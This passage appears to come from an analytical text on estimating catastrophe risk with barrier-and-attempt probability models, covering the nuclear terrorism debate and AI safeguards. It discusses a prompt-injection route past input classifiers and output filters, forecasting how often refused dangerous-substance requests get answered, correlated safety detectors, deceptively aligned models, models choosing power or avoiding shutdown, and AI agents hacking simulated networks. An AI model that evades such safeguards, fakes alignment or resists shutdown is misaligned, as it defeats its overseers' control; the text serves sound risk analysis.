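expected successes = N₁q₁ + N₂q₂ + …

where N₁ is the number of attempts by the first route and q₁ is the chance that each of them succeeds.

Suppose intruders can reach a company's customer records by two routes. The main route has four barriers with p = 0.1, so q is 1 in 10,000. The other goes through a forgotten backup server and has only two such barriers, so q is 1 in 100. With 100 independent attempts on each route, the expected number of successes is 0.01 on the main route and 1 through the backup server. The table shows the effect of adding one more barrier with p = 0.1 in different places.

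| Change | Expected successes | P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.01 | 63.8% |
| Extra barrier on the main route | 1.001 | 63.4% |
| Main route closed completely | 1 | 63.4% |
| Extra barrier on the backup server | 0.11 | 10.4% |
| Extra barrier that both routes must pass | 0.101 | 9.6% |

Strengthening the main route barely reduces P, and closing it completely would reduce P no further, to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. Putting the same barrier on the backup server instead cuts P by a factor of six.

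The saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link applies to parallel routes, because each link, like each route, is a separate way to fail. Vatn quotes it for this kind of system, where the least reliable component is the one to improve. The saying is false of barriers that an attacker must pass one after another. An attempt can't be more likely to pass all of them than to pass the strongest, so one weak barrier doesn't make the whole series weak.

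Engineers represent parallel routes and serial barriers together in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to the component failures behind it. Each route corresponds to a minimal cut set, which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines as a smallest combination of component failures that is enough to cause the system failure. The handbook estimates the probability of system failure by multiplying the probabilities within each set and adding the products. This estimate is accurate to within about 10% if every component's failure probability is below 0.1.

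The easiest route accounts for most of the expected successes only if there aren't too many other routes. With 100 attempts on each route, a thousand routes with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt would contribute ten expected successes, ten times as many as the backup server. A defender in that position would do better to look for a barrier that all the routes share.

The easiest route matters even more when attackers know the routes. If all 200 intruders in the example went through the backup server, P would rise from 63.8% to 86.6%. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), a rational attacker with a single valuable target takes the cheapest path to it, so the best defence makes the cheapest path as expensive as possible. To do this, the defender chooses the cheapest-to-defend set of steps that includes at least one step from every path, and spreads the budget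 over that set, which forms a perimeter around the target. Azaiez and Bier reach a similar rule for systems that fail when any one component does. The defender spends on the component most attractive to attackers until it is only as attractive as the next, then on both together, and less attractive components may get nothing.

The easiest route changes as the defender adds barriers. In the prompt-injection example, a user can also ask for a document they have no right to see, and the model, the input classifier and the output filter let every such request through. Access control on the documents cuts this route's success rate from 100% to 2%. The hidden instruction is then the easiest of the three routes, since it still succeeds 42% of the time after the output filter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes having a second model, with no power to act, read untrusted documents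 and pass on only a summary. This cuts the rate to 4.2%. Typing the instructions directly, at 6%, is now the easiest route, and further work on hidden instructions would do little to stop it.

All of this assumes that the defender knows every route. If they overlook one, their estimate of the risk will be too low, sometimes far too low, whereas overlooking a barrier makes the estimate too high. If the company in the example had forgotten its backup server, it would have estimated P at 1% instead of the true 63.8%.

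## Where the numbers of barriers and attempts, and their probabilities, come from

The calculations so far took N, k and p as given. For a real danger, someone has to estimate these values, and careful people can reach very different estimates, as they have in a long dispute about nuclear terrorism.

### Twenty barriers or three

The political scientist Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, lists twenty barriers that a terrorist group would have to pass to explode a home-made atomic bomb in a foreign country. The group must find poorly guarded uranium, corrupt insiders who then stay loyal, cross borders, gather a skilled team in secret, build a bomb it can't test, and so on until the bomb goes off. If the group has a 50% chance at each barrier, which Mueller considers absurdly generous, then

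q = 0.5^20 = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. At one chance in three, which Mueller finds somewhat more realistic, q is 1 in 3,486,784,401.

The probability of an explosion stays low even with many attempts. Because q is so small, P is almost exactly Nq. A hundred attempts therefore have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an explosion if the chance of clearing each barrier is 50%, and about 1 in 35 million if it is one in three. With a thousand attempts, each probability is about ten times higher. Mueller thinks a dozen or so attempts are conceivable but hundreds are unrealistic, and he expects later attempts to get harder as defenders repair the weaknesses that earlier ones exposed.

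Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, uses the same two rules of probability and gets 29% for a single decade. Bunn's example has two capable terrorist groups, each with a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a bomb or the material for one. That comes to 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade. Each attempt takes one of four routes:

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of acquiring the material | Product |
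| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20. A group that has the material has a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it, so q is 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. With six attempts, P is 1 − 0.944^6, or 29%. Bunn offers these inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own.

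Bunn's q is almost 200 million times Mueller's lower figure, and most of that gap comes from k, the number of barriers. The number of attempts doesn't explain why Bunn's estimate is higher, since Mueller assumes a dozen and Bunn six. Bunn's attempts face three barriers: getting the material, building the bomb and delivering it. If each had Mueller's one-in-three pass probability, q would be 1/27, and six attempts would give a P of 20%. With twenty barriers, the same p and the same six attempts give a P of 1 in 580 million.

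Whether k is three or twenty depends on how the analyst divides up the terrorists' task. Mueller points out that the list could be longer, since some entries combine several requirements. The fifth, for instance, requires among other things that the stolen uranium not be fake, part of a police sting or of poor quality. Counting these as three separate barriers raises k to 22 and, at one in three each, lowers q ninefold to 1 in 31 billion, even though the task is no harder than before.

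So p has to change when k does. Mueller points out in a note that Bunn's 40% for building the bomb covers eight of the twenty barriers, which works out at nearly 90% for each, and that the 70% for delivery covers five more, at over 90% each. Mueller calls such odds wildly favourable to the terrorists. Conversely, at 50% for each of the eight barriers, a group that already has its uranium and has smuggled it to safety would succeed in building a bomb one time in 256. If that is too low, then 50% per barrier is too low as well, even though it sounds generous.

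### Which barriers belong on the list

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defense, judged in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years was more likely than not. In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009), he wrote that an earlier version of Mueller's list "misunderstands probabilistic risk assessment". He argued that a group would complete some of the steps before it tried to acquire any material, so their probability should be 100%. He considered other steps unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country.

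The objection about completed steps concerns where an attempt begins. Suppose 100 groups want a bomb and one in ten manages to recruit a competent team. An analyst can count 100 attempts and treat recruitment as a barrier with p = 0.1, or count ten attempts and leave recruitment out. Expected successes are the same either way. An analyst who counts only the ten groups with teams but still multiplies by 0.1 for recruitment underestimates expected successes by a factor of ten. Bunn counts only groups capable enough to have some chance of success, so Bunn's q should be higher than Mueller's even if the two agreed about every fact.

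Allison is right that unnecessary steps should be removed from the list, but removing a few makes little difference. Each removal only doubles q if p is 50%, or triples it if p is one in three. For six attempts to make an explosion more likely than not, q has to be at least about 11%, which allows at most three barriers at 50%. Allison would have to remove seventeen of the twenty barriers or show that most of them are easy to pass.

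Allison argues in much of his reply that they are easy. He reports that when a senator asked the three main US weapons laboratories whether they could make a crude bomb if they had the nuclear material, they said yes and built a device from parts on open sale. This is good evidence that the parts are available, but weaker evidence that a group with no weapons designers could build a bomb.

For the smuggling barriers, both sides use data on cocaine. Allison cites figures that about 275 tonnes a year reach Mexico on the way to the United States and that the authorities seize about 36, which would put the pass probability at 87%. Mueller cites estimates that between 35% and 70% of the cocaine sent from South America never arrives, which would put it between 30% and 65%. The figures cover different stretches of the journey, and it isn't obvious which stretch resembles moving a bomb. Mueller adds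 that drug smugglers can lose much of their cargo and carry on, whereas a group with one bomb can't. That difference doesn't affect p, but it may deter groups from trying, which would lower N.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into many required steps and giving each a moderate probability. Writers on forecasting call this the multiple stage fallacy. The estimate comes out too low because people are reluctant to assign probabilities close to 100%. Suppose an event is 90% likely and depends on twenty steps. An analyst who gives each step 95%, which already seems high, ends up with 36%. Reaching 90% requires about 99.5% per step, which looks overconfident.

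Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each p is estimated for a group that has already passed the earlier barriers, as the definition of p requires. Someone who has to call twenty coin tosses correctly has a one-in-a-million chance, because getting nineteen right doesn't help with the twentieth. In most projects, though, a group that has passed the earlier barriers is more likely to pass the later ones. A group that has kept its plans secret through a theft, a border crossing and the recruitment of a dozen specialists is probably good at keeping secrets, and at least five of Mueller's twenty barriers involve secrecy or loyalty.

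This can change the answer enormously. Suppose a third of groups are highly competent and pass every barrier 90% of the time, while the rest pass each one only 5% of the time. Averaged over all groups, the pass probability at any barrier is

1/3 × 0.90 + 2/3 × 0.05 = 1/3

Incompetent groups drop out early, so the pass probability rises from one barrier to the next. Of the groups that reach the second barrier, nine in ten are competent, and the pass probability there is 82%. It is 89% at the third barrier and about 90% from then on. The true q is one third of 0.9^20, or about 1 in 25. An analyst who judged the barriers one by one, with a typical group in mind, would instead assign one in three to all twenty and get Mueller's 1 in 3.5 billion.

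Mueller intends the barriers to be independent, or effectively so, and argues that even a thousandfold correction for any links between them would leave the odds at one in 3.5 million. The example with two kinds of group needs a correction by a factor of about 140 million. Real groups surely don't divide so neatly, and a group that is good at secrecy may be bad at metalwork. Mueller suggests that a group which recruits for loyalty may have to accept less skill. Still, the thousandfold figure is a guess, and with twenty barriers the correction can be far larger.

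People who doubt a danger can make a similar criticism of those who fear it. Listing many alternative routes and giving each a small but non-negligible probability inflates the total, just as listing many steps shrinks it. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one works, and twenty give 64%. If an analyst is reluctant to assign probabilities as low as 0.1%, listing enough routes will make almost any outcome look likely.

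Here too, the solution is to ask what each item adds to the ones before it. A new route matters only to the extent that it would work when the others had failed, and attempts on it often replace attempts on other routes. Bunn's model accounts for this because the four routes' shares of attempts add up to one, so a fifth route would have to draw attempts from the rest. If Bunn had let every attempt try all four routes independently, the chance of acquiring the material would have been 57% instead of 20%.

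Omitting a route distorts an estimate most when the main route looks close to impossible. Mueller's figure covers only bombs that terrorists build from stolen uranium. They might also steal a finished bomb or get one from a government, but Mueller sets these routes aside, partly because even most of the alarmed experts think them considerably less likely. Those experts, however, are comparing them with a main route that they consider fairly likely. In Bunn's example, supply by a state leads to an explosion in 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.7 of attempts, or about 1 in 360. If the true figure were only one in a million, that route would still account for nearly all the remaining danger when Mueller's calculation gives terrorists a one-in-three chance of overcoming each barrier.

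### Comparing the published estimates

Downes and Hobbs (2017) write in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* that expert estimates of the yearly probability of a nuclear terrorist attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two. Neither figure is yearly. The low one is Mueller's estimate of the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the high one is Allison's estimate of the chance of at least one success in a decade. With six attempts per decade, Mueller's estimate implies a 1 in 580 million chance of at least one success in a decade, so the two still differ by a factor of about 300 million.

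Confusing the chance of success per attempt with the chance per year could, in some cases, change a model's conclusion. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, shows that a yearly risk of 10% grows to 99.5% over fifty years, while a yearly risk of 1% grows to 39.5%. Bunn's article mixes up the two probabilities when estimating the effect of a policy that removes a fifth of the terrorist groups and cuts the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%. The cut should apply to the 5.6% chance per attempt, but Bunn applies it to the 3.4% chance per year. This gives a ten-year risk of 9.4%, instead of the 15% that follows from the model's own rules.

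Allison backed the 2004 estimate with bets, staking $51 against colleagues' $49 that an attack would happen by the end of 2014, and lost. In 2018 Allison stood by the estimate, arguing that one decade is like one toss of a slightly weighted coin, and put the chance of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51% or higher. No attack happened in that period either.

If the risk was 51% in each decade, two quiet decades had a probability of 0.49 × 0.49, or 24%, so they hardly refute Allison's estimate. But two quiet decades were almost certain if the risk was negligible, which makes them about four times as likely as under his estimate. Someone who thought in 2004 that Allison's estimate and a negligible risk were equally likely to be right should by now give Allison's about 19%. The record is much stronger evidence against the estimate of the physicist Richard Garwin, whom Allison cites. Garwin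 told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% per year, and seventeen quiet years at that rate have a probability of about 2%.

We can't use past experience to distinguish between very small risks. Whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand per decade or one in a billion, we would expect to have seen none so far, and we have seen none. But a government should spend very different amounts on the two risks.

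Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", one with too little data for any number to mean much. They add that models like Bunn's come from engineering, where parts fail at steady rates. Terrorists change their plans when defences change, and they needn't take the steps in a fixed order. Downes and Hobbs would still use the models to find out where people disagree. That seems right for the dispute between Mueller and Bunn, where experts can use the numbers to identify a question they can discuss, namely how often a group that already had the uranium would manage to build a bomb. But limiting every figure to that use goes too far, since even this sparse record is evidence against Garwin's.

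### What to count as an attempt

Choosing N raises a similar problem, because the analyst has to decide what counts as one attempt. Bunn criticises earlier models of nuclear theft that gave every facility its own fixed probability of theft, so doubling the number of facilities doubled the estimated risk. In reality, a few groups make a few attempts, however many facilities there are.

With AI systems, N could count model instances, deployments or actors. A *model instance* is one running copy of a model, working on one task or conversation. A *deployment* is one organisation's use of a model for some purpose, such as a bank's customer-service assistant, with its own instructions, permissions and safeguards. A single deployment may run millions of instances. An *actor* is a person, company, group or government that decides whether to make an attempt and which systems to use.

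The best unit for counting attempts depends on where the attempts originate. If the worry is that people will use a chatbot to help make a weapon, the natural unit is the actor. If the worry is that an AI system will itself do something harmful, the best unit may be the instance, or the deployment if the harm comes from instructions that all the instances in a deployment share.

q must be the probability that one of the units counted in N causes a catastrophe. Suppose ten companies each run 1,000 instances, and each instance independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Counting instances gives N = 10,000 and P = 63%. Counting each company's deployment as one attempt gives N = 10. In that case q is the chance that at least one of a deployment's 1,000 instances causes a catastrophe, which is 9.5%, and P is again 63%. Using N = 10 with the q for a single instance would wrongly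 give P = 0.1%.

Most uses of a system are not attempts at anything harmful, so N is the number of uses, or users, multiplied by the share who try. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The table assumes that some share of them make one attempt each, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

| Share of users who make an attempt | Attempts (N) | Expected successes | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
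| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million | 120 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.2 | 0.00012 | 0.012% |

Estimating the number of attempts from the number of users requires knowing what share of users make an attempt. That share is hard to estimate because people who intend harm hide it, and novelists, students and safety testers send similar requests. The definition of an attempt affects both the share and q. A loose definition includes many idle or half-hearted users, who have almost no chance of success, while a strict one includes only a few determined people with a much better chance. An analyst who takes N from the loose definition and q from the strict one will greatly overestimate the danger.

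Stronger barriers can also reduce the number of attempts, N, by deterring attackers, as in Azaiez and Bier's model. Bunn models a security programme that halves the success rate of thefts and cuts that of black-market purchases by 40%. In the model, this lowers the ten-year risk from 29% to 17%. Bunn also assumes that the worse odds would lead each group to make 20% fewer attempts, which lowers the risk further to 14%.

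### What a clean test record shows

Where testing is possible, it is a better source for q than judgement. If each of n independent attempts has a true chance q of success, the probability that none succeeds is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−nq) when q is small. This equals 5% when nq is about 3. If q were above 3/n, all n attempts would fail less than one time in twenty, so when testers see no successes, statisticians take 3/n as the upper limit on q at 95% confidence.

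A thousand clean tests put the limit at 0.3%. That is reassuring if ten people will ever make an attempt. If a million will, the tests still allow for 3,000 successes. Even a clean test for every real attempt, so that n equals N, leaves room for three expected successes and a P of 95%. To show that P is below some small target L, a tester needs Nq to be below L, which requires

n = 3N/L

For a target of 1%, that means 300 clean tests for every real attempt. With 12,000 attempts it means 3.6 million tests. (Testing the steps of an attempt separately can give a tighter limit from fewer tests.)

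The limit is only the highest value of q that the tests fail to exclude. The true value may be far lower, and a q of zero would produce the same clean record. Very few tests rule out little. For example, Bunn gives a 20% chance of success on the black market, but the history behind that figure, as Downes and Hobbs point out, consists of two groups that tried to buy nuclear material this way and failed. For n = 2 the approximation breaks down, and the exact limit is 1 − √0.05, or 78%. The history is therefore compatible with both Bunn's 20% and a chance of one in a billion.

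All this applies only to attempts like the ones in the tests. The limit doesn't cover real attackers who are more skilled than the testers or who think of something the testers didn't.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A clean record is more informative if the tester can see how close each attempt came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses this idea to predict harmful outputs that never appear in testing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question that it nearly always refuses may still have, say, a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers measure that chance for every question in a test set, so they get a different probability for each refused question, where an ordinary test would record zero for all of them.

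Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of questions will tend to include some with even higher ones. The method estimates how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the set grows. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and measures how rare scores that high are among the questions tested. Extreme value theory suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of this rarity should form a straight line when plotted against the score. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to much larger sets of questions.

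Suppose the worst of 100 questions gets a harmful answer one time in a million (10^−6), and the worst of 1,000 gets one one time in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst of 10,000 questions should then get a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60.

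To check the method, the researchers had a model write large numbers of questions seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with the results of simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% for misuse forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000. The forecasts were too low, the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a standard bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

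The bad misses were very large, however. The average error across the main tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Knowing the worst question's chance of success to within a factor of ten is very useful, but a developer can't tell in advance whether a particular forecast is that accurate.

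The researchers also forecast what they call aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when each question gets a single reply. This is P, with a different q for each attempt. It could be high even when no single question was likely to get a harmful answer. When the researchers used 1,000 questions to forecast this risk for simulated deployments of up to 500,000 questions, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

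In another experiment, each unit was a set of standing instructions of the kind a company might give its AI assistant, which is closer to a deployment. The researchers generated 100,000 of these sets and forecast how often such instructions would lead a model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts again beat the simpler method overall, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not match what it would do when free to act.

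The experiments used models from 2024 and mostly measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less work than judging whole answers. In a smaller test with complete answers, the method correctly predicted three times in four whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time. The simulated attackers did not learn from refusals, and the deployment questions were the same kind as the test questions. The researchers expect the trend to hold for billions of questions, but going from 90,000 to 1.2 billion extends it by another factor of 13,000, far beyond what they could check.

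For misuse, the method estimates the chance of passing one barrier, the model's refusal to help. Someone who obtains instructions for making a dangerous substance still has to make and use it, and those barriers need separate estimates.

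## Barriers that fail together

The simplest way to estimate q is to estimate the probability of passing each barrier separately and multiply these probabilities, which assumes that the barriers fail independently. Without that assumption, q could take a wide range of values. An attempt that passes every barrier must have passed the strongest one, so q can't exceed the smallest single pass probability. But q can equal that probability, however many barriers there are, if every attempt that passes the strongest barrier also passes all the others.

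Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of passing each of four barriers (p = 0.1). If the barriers are independent, the chance q of passing all four is 1 in 10,000, and the chance P that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 9.5%. If the attempts that pass one barrier are exactly those that pass the others, q is 1 in 10 and P is almost 100%. Testing each barrier separately would not distinguish these cases, because each barrier lets through 10% of attempts in both.

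Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proves that when several detectors screen requests to an AI model and its answers, the chance that all of them miss a catastrophic request is at most the miss rate of the best detector. That chance falls to the product of the miss rates if the misses are independent, but Eslamimehr calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because detectors that share training data, an underlying model or infrastructure tend to fail together.

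For two barriers there is an exact formula, which Eslamimehr also gives:

q = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the correlation between passing one barrier and passing the other. It is 0 if the barriers are independent, and 1 if they have the same p and every attempt either passes both or fails both. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles q for two barriers with p = 0.1, from 0.01 to 0.019. For two barriers with p = 0.01, it multiplies q by about eleven, from 0.0001 to 0.00109. The factor is larger for strong barriers because q would be so small if they were independent.

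Dependence can also help the defender. A thief who moves stolen money in small sums gets past a check on large transfers, but the number of transfers sets off a check on frequency. If passing one barrier always meant failing another, q would be zero. Dependence that helps the attacker is probably more common, though, since skill, money and inside help are useful at most barriers.

### A common cause

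A corrupt administrator who can switch off every safeguard is a *common cause*, a single condition that makes several barriers fail at once. Let c be the chance that an attempt has such help. In the remaining 1 − c of attempts, the barriers work independently, so

q = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose one attempt in a thousand has the administrator's help, so c = 0.001. With four barriers at p = 0.1, q is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent barriers. The table shows the effect of adding barriers when each of 1,000 attempts has an independent chance of getting the help.

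| Barriers (k) | q if independent | q with c = 0.001 | P if independent | P with c = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 63.2% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 9.5% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 | 1.0% | 63.6% |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 | 0.1% | 63.3% |

With the common cause, the fifth barrier cuts q by 8%, compared with 90% if the barriers were independent. This is because ten out of eleven attempts that get past the first four barriers do so with the administrator's help, and the administrator can switch off the fifth as well. Adding more barriers cannot bring q below c. The logarithmic formula for how many barriers a defender needs, which made huge numbers of attempts look manageable, therefore fails when the target for q is below c.

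Eslamimehr derives the same floor and concludes that a developer who wants to certify that q is below some target must first get c below it. Improving the individual detectors can't bring q below the target if c is above it. Eslamimehr therefore argues for using detectors from different vendors, trained on different data.

Testing the barriers one at a time won't reveal the problem. In the example, the possibility of bribing the administrator raises each barrier's measured pass rate only from 10% to 10.09%, and a tester would need more than 400,000 tries at a barrier to detect the difference reliably. Testing complete attempts is much more informative, because 3,000 of them should produce about three successes, compared with 0.3 if the barriers were independent. But this works only if the tests include the common cause at its real frequency, and few tests include attempts at bribery.

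The floor also depends on the common cause being certain to defeat every barrier. If the administrator could only weaken the barriers, raising each p to 0.5, the one attempt in a thousand that has help would add 0.001 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.00006, to q. This would raise q by 62% rather than elevenfold, and each further barrier would still stop half of the helped attempts that reached it.

### Attempts of unequal skill

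No administrator is needed for barriers to fail together. It is enough that some attackers are better than others.

Suppose 99% of attempts have a 0.1 chance of passing each of four barriers, and 1% have a 0.5 chance. Within each group the barriers are independent. Then

q = 0.99 × 0.1⁴ + 0.01 × 0.5⁴ = 0.000099 + 0.000625 = 0.000724

The average pass probability is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.104. Raising that average to the fourth power gives 0.000117, but the true q is about six times higher, and the skilled 1% account for 86% of it. With 1,000 attempts, P is 52%, compared with the 11% calculated from the average.

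Unskilled attempts drop out early, as the incompetent terrorist groups did, so the pass probability rises from one barrier to the next:

| Barrier | Skilled share of the attempts that reach it | Pass probability there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.104 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.119 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.181 |
| 4 | 56% | 0.323 |
| 5, if added | 86% | 0.445 |

A fifth barrier just like the other four would let through nearly half of the attempts that reached it, so extra barriers reduce q much less than their average pass probability suggests. Enough of them would still bring q close to zero, because even skilled attempts fail half the time at every barrier, whereas a common cause that defeats every barrier would keep q above a fixed minimum.

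Lohn's use of a single average p for all barriers overstates q if the barriers differ in strength and understates it if the attackers differ in skill. The understatement occurs only if the same attackers do well at every barrier. If half of the attempts had pass probabilities of 0.19 and 0.01 at two barriers, and the other half had 0.01 and 0.19, the average would be 0.1 at each barrier but q would be 0.0019, well below the 0.01 obtained by multiplying the averages.

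Differences in skill also mean that the barrier with the lowest average pass rate may not be the best one to add. Suppose one candidate stops nine in ten unskilled attempts and no skilled ones. It lets through only 11% of a typical mix of attempts, but adding it to the other four barriers cuts q by just 12%. A second candidate stops half of the skilled attempts and no unskilled ones. It lets through 99.5% of the same mix, but adding it instead cuts q by 43%.

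For the same reason, the number of attempts, N, can be a poor guide to P. Ten skilled attempts alone give a P of 48%, while 990 unskilled ones give 9%. If AI brings in thousands of new attackers no better than the existing unskilled ones, they may add less danger than a few more skilled attackers would.

### Separate designs with the same faults

A defender might hope to make barriers independent by having different people build them. Software engineers once hoped to do the same for programs with a method called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works well if the versions fail independently.

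Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 programs by students at two universities. Each student worked alone from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. In 1984, after each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time.

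If the programs had failed independently, the chance of two or more failing on the same case would roughly equal the product of the two failure rates in each pair of programs, added up over all pairs. This gives about 0.00013, or about 130 cases in a million. The actual number was 1,255, almost ten times as many. The estimate gets worse with each additional program counted as an independent layer. For three or more programs failing together, the same method gives less than one case, but there were 704.

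The failures of one pair of programs, written at different universities, overlapped as much as possible. One program failed 323 times in a million cases and the other failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3, but the second program failed on all 323 cases where the first failed. A system that failed only when both programs did would have been exactly as reliable as the better program alone.

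The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all turned up at both universities, so the students had made the same subtle mistakes separately rather than just copying one another. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same answer as comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. In questionnaires, the students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

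The experiment tested only one short program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson don't claim that other software would give the same result. But the experiment shows that separate work by different people doesn't guarantee independence. A defender would need to check that the barriers fail on different cases.

The same question arises for alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make AI systems behave safely. Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, all ten fail one time in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

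To see which is closer to the truth, they check seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to share its developers' aims during training. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies now train models: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly; a version in which another AI does the rating; and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalise from alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be much less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable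 future.

Some combinations of safety techniques share fewer failure conditions. One example pairs AI debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge, with representation engineering, in which developers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, dangerous generalisation is the only one of the seven conditions that threatens both, although nobody has yet shown that the two can be combined in a leading model.

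For the product rule, this means that multiplying the failure rates of today's standard techniques would give too low an answer. It doesn't show how much too low. Dung and Mai count a condition if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques can share a condition without always failing together. The analysis rests on argument instead of measurement, contains no estimates of c, and is in their own words "highly exploratory". (Some of the conditions would also affect every copy of a model, and so link whole attempts as well as barriers.)

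Researchers often have good reason to prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances. Suppose four barriers each fail with probability p = 0.1, and a common cause defeats all of them with probability c = 0.001. Adding a fifth barrier with p = 0.01 that the common cause also defeats lowers q, the probability that every barrier fails, by 9%. Adding one with p = 0.5 that the common cause doesn't affect lowers q by half, even though that barrier fails fifty times as often.

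### The product rule on measured chains

AI agents now complete multi-stage tasks often enough for researchers to compare the product rule with real results. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 1,148 simulated company networks in which an agent had to break into three machines in order. They gave each of four AI models one run on every network, along with information about the target services and their known vulnerabilities.

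The best model, Kimi-K3, completed at least one stage in 73.8% of runs, at least two in 64.2%, and all three in 55.7%. Of the runs that completed the first stage, 87.0% (64.2/73.8) completed the second. Of the runs that completed the second, 86.8% (55.7/64.2) completed the third.

The results are best compared with an estimate that uses only the measured first-stage pass rate and assumes the later stages are equal and independent. For the other three models, the average later pass rate in the table is the square root of the share of first-stage successes that finished.

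| Model | Passed first stage | Average pass rate at later stages | Passed all three | First-stage rate cubed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 86.9% | 55.7% | 40.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 81.0% | 41.2% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 79.1% | 36.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 72.8% | 23.5% | 8.7% |

All four models finished more often than the cube of their first-stage pass rate, which is what three equally hard, independent stages would give. They beat it by a factor of 1.4 for the strongest model and 2.7 for the weakest. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that between 24.5% and 47.0% of runs that passed the first stage failed later, but with equal and independent stages those figures would have been 46% and 80%. The pattern also appears when agents get much less help. In separate runs where Kimi-K3 was given only the entry address and the objective, it passed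 the first stage 46.3% of the time and finished 15.1% of the time, compared with the 9.9% expected from cubing its first-stage rate.

Differences between attempts would produce this result. Some networks are easier for a given model, and the runs that pass the first stage come disproportionately from those networks. Other tests of AI agents also show such differences. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

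But differences in difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The survivors would keep getting better suited to their networks, so Kimi-K3's pass rate should have risen again at the third stage, but it stayed at 87%. A simpler account fits all three of the model's figures: 15% of runs had no chance, and the other 85% passed each stage independently with p = 0.87. Then 74% would pass the first stage, 64% the first two and 56% all three. Some of that 15% may be refusals, which Jiang and colleagues count as failures. On this account, the product rule works for the runs that had a chance.

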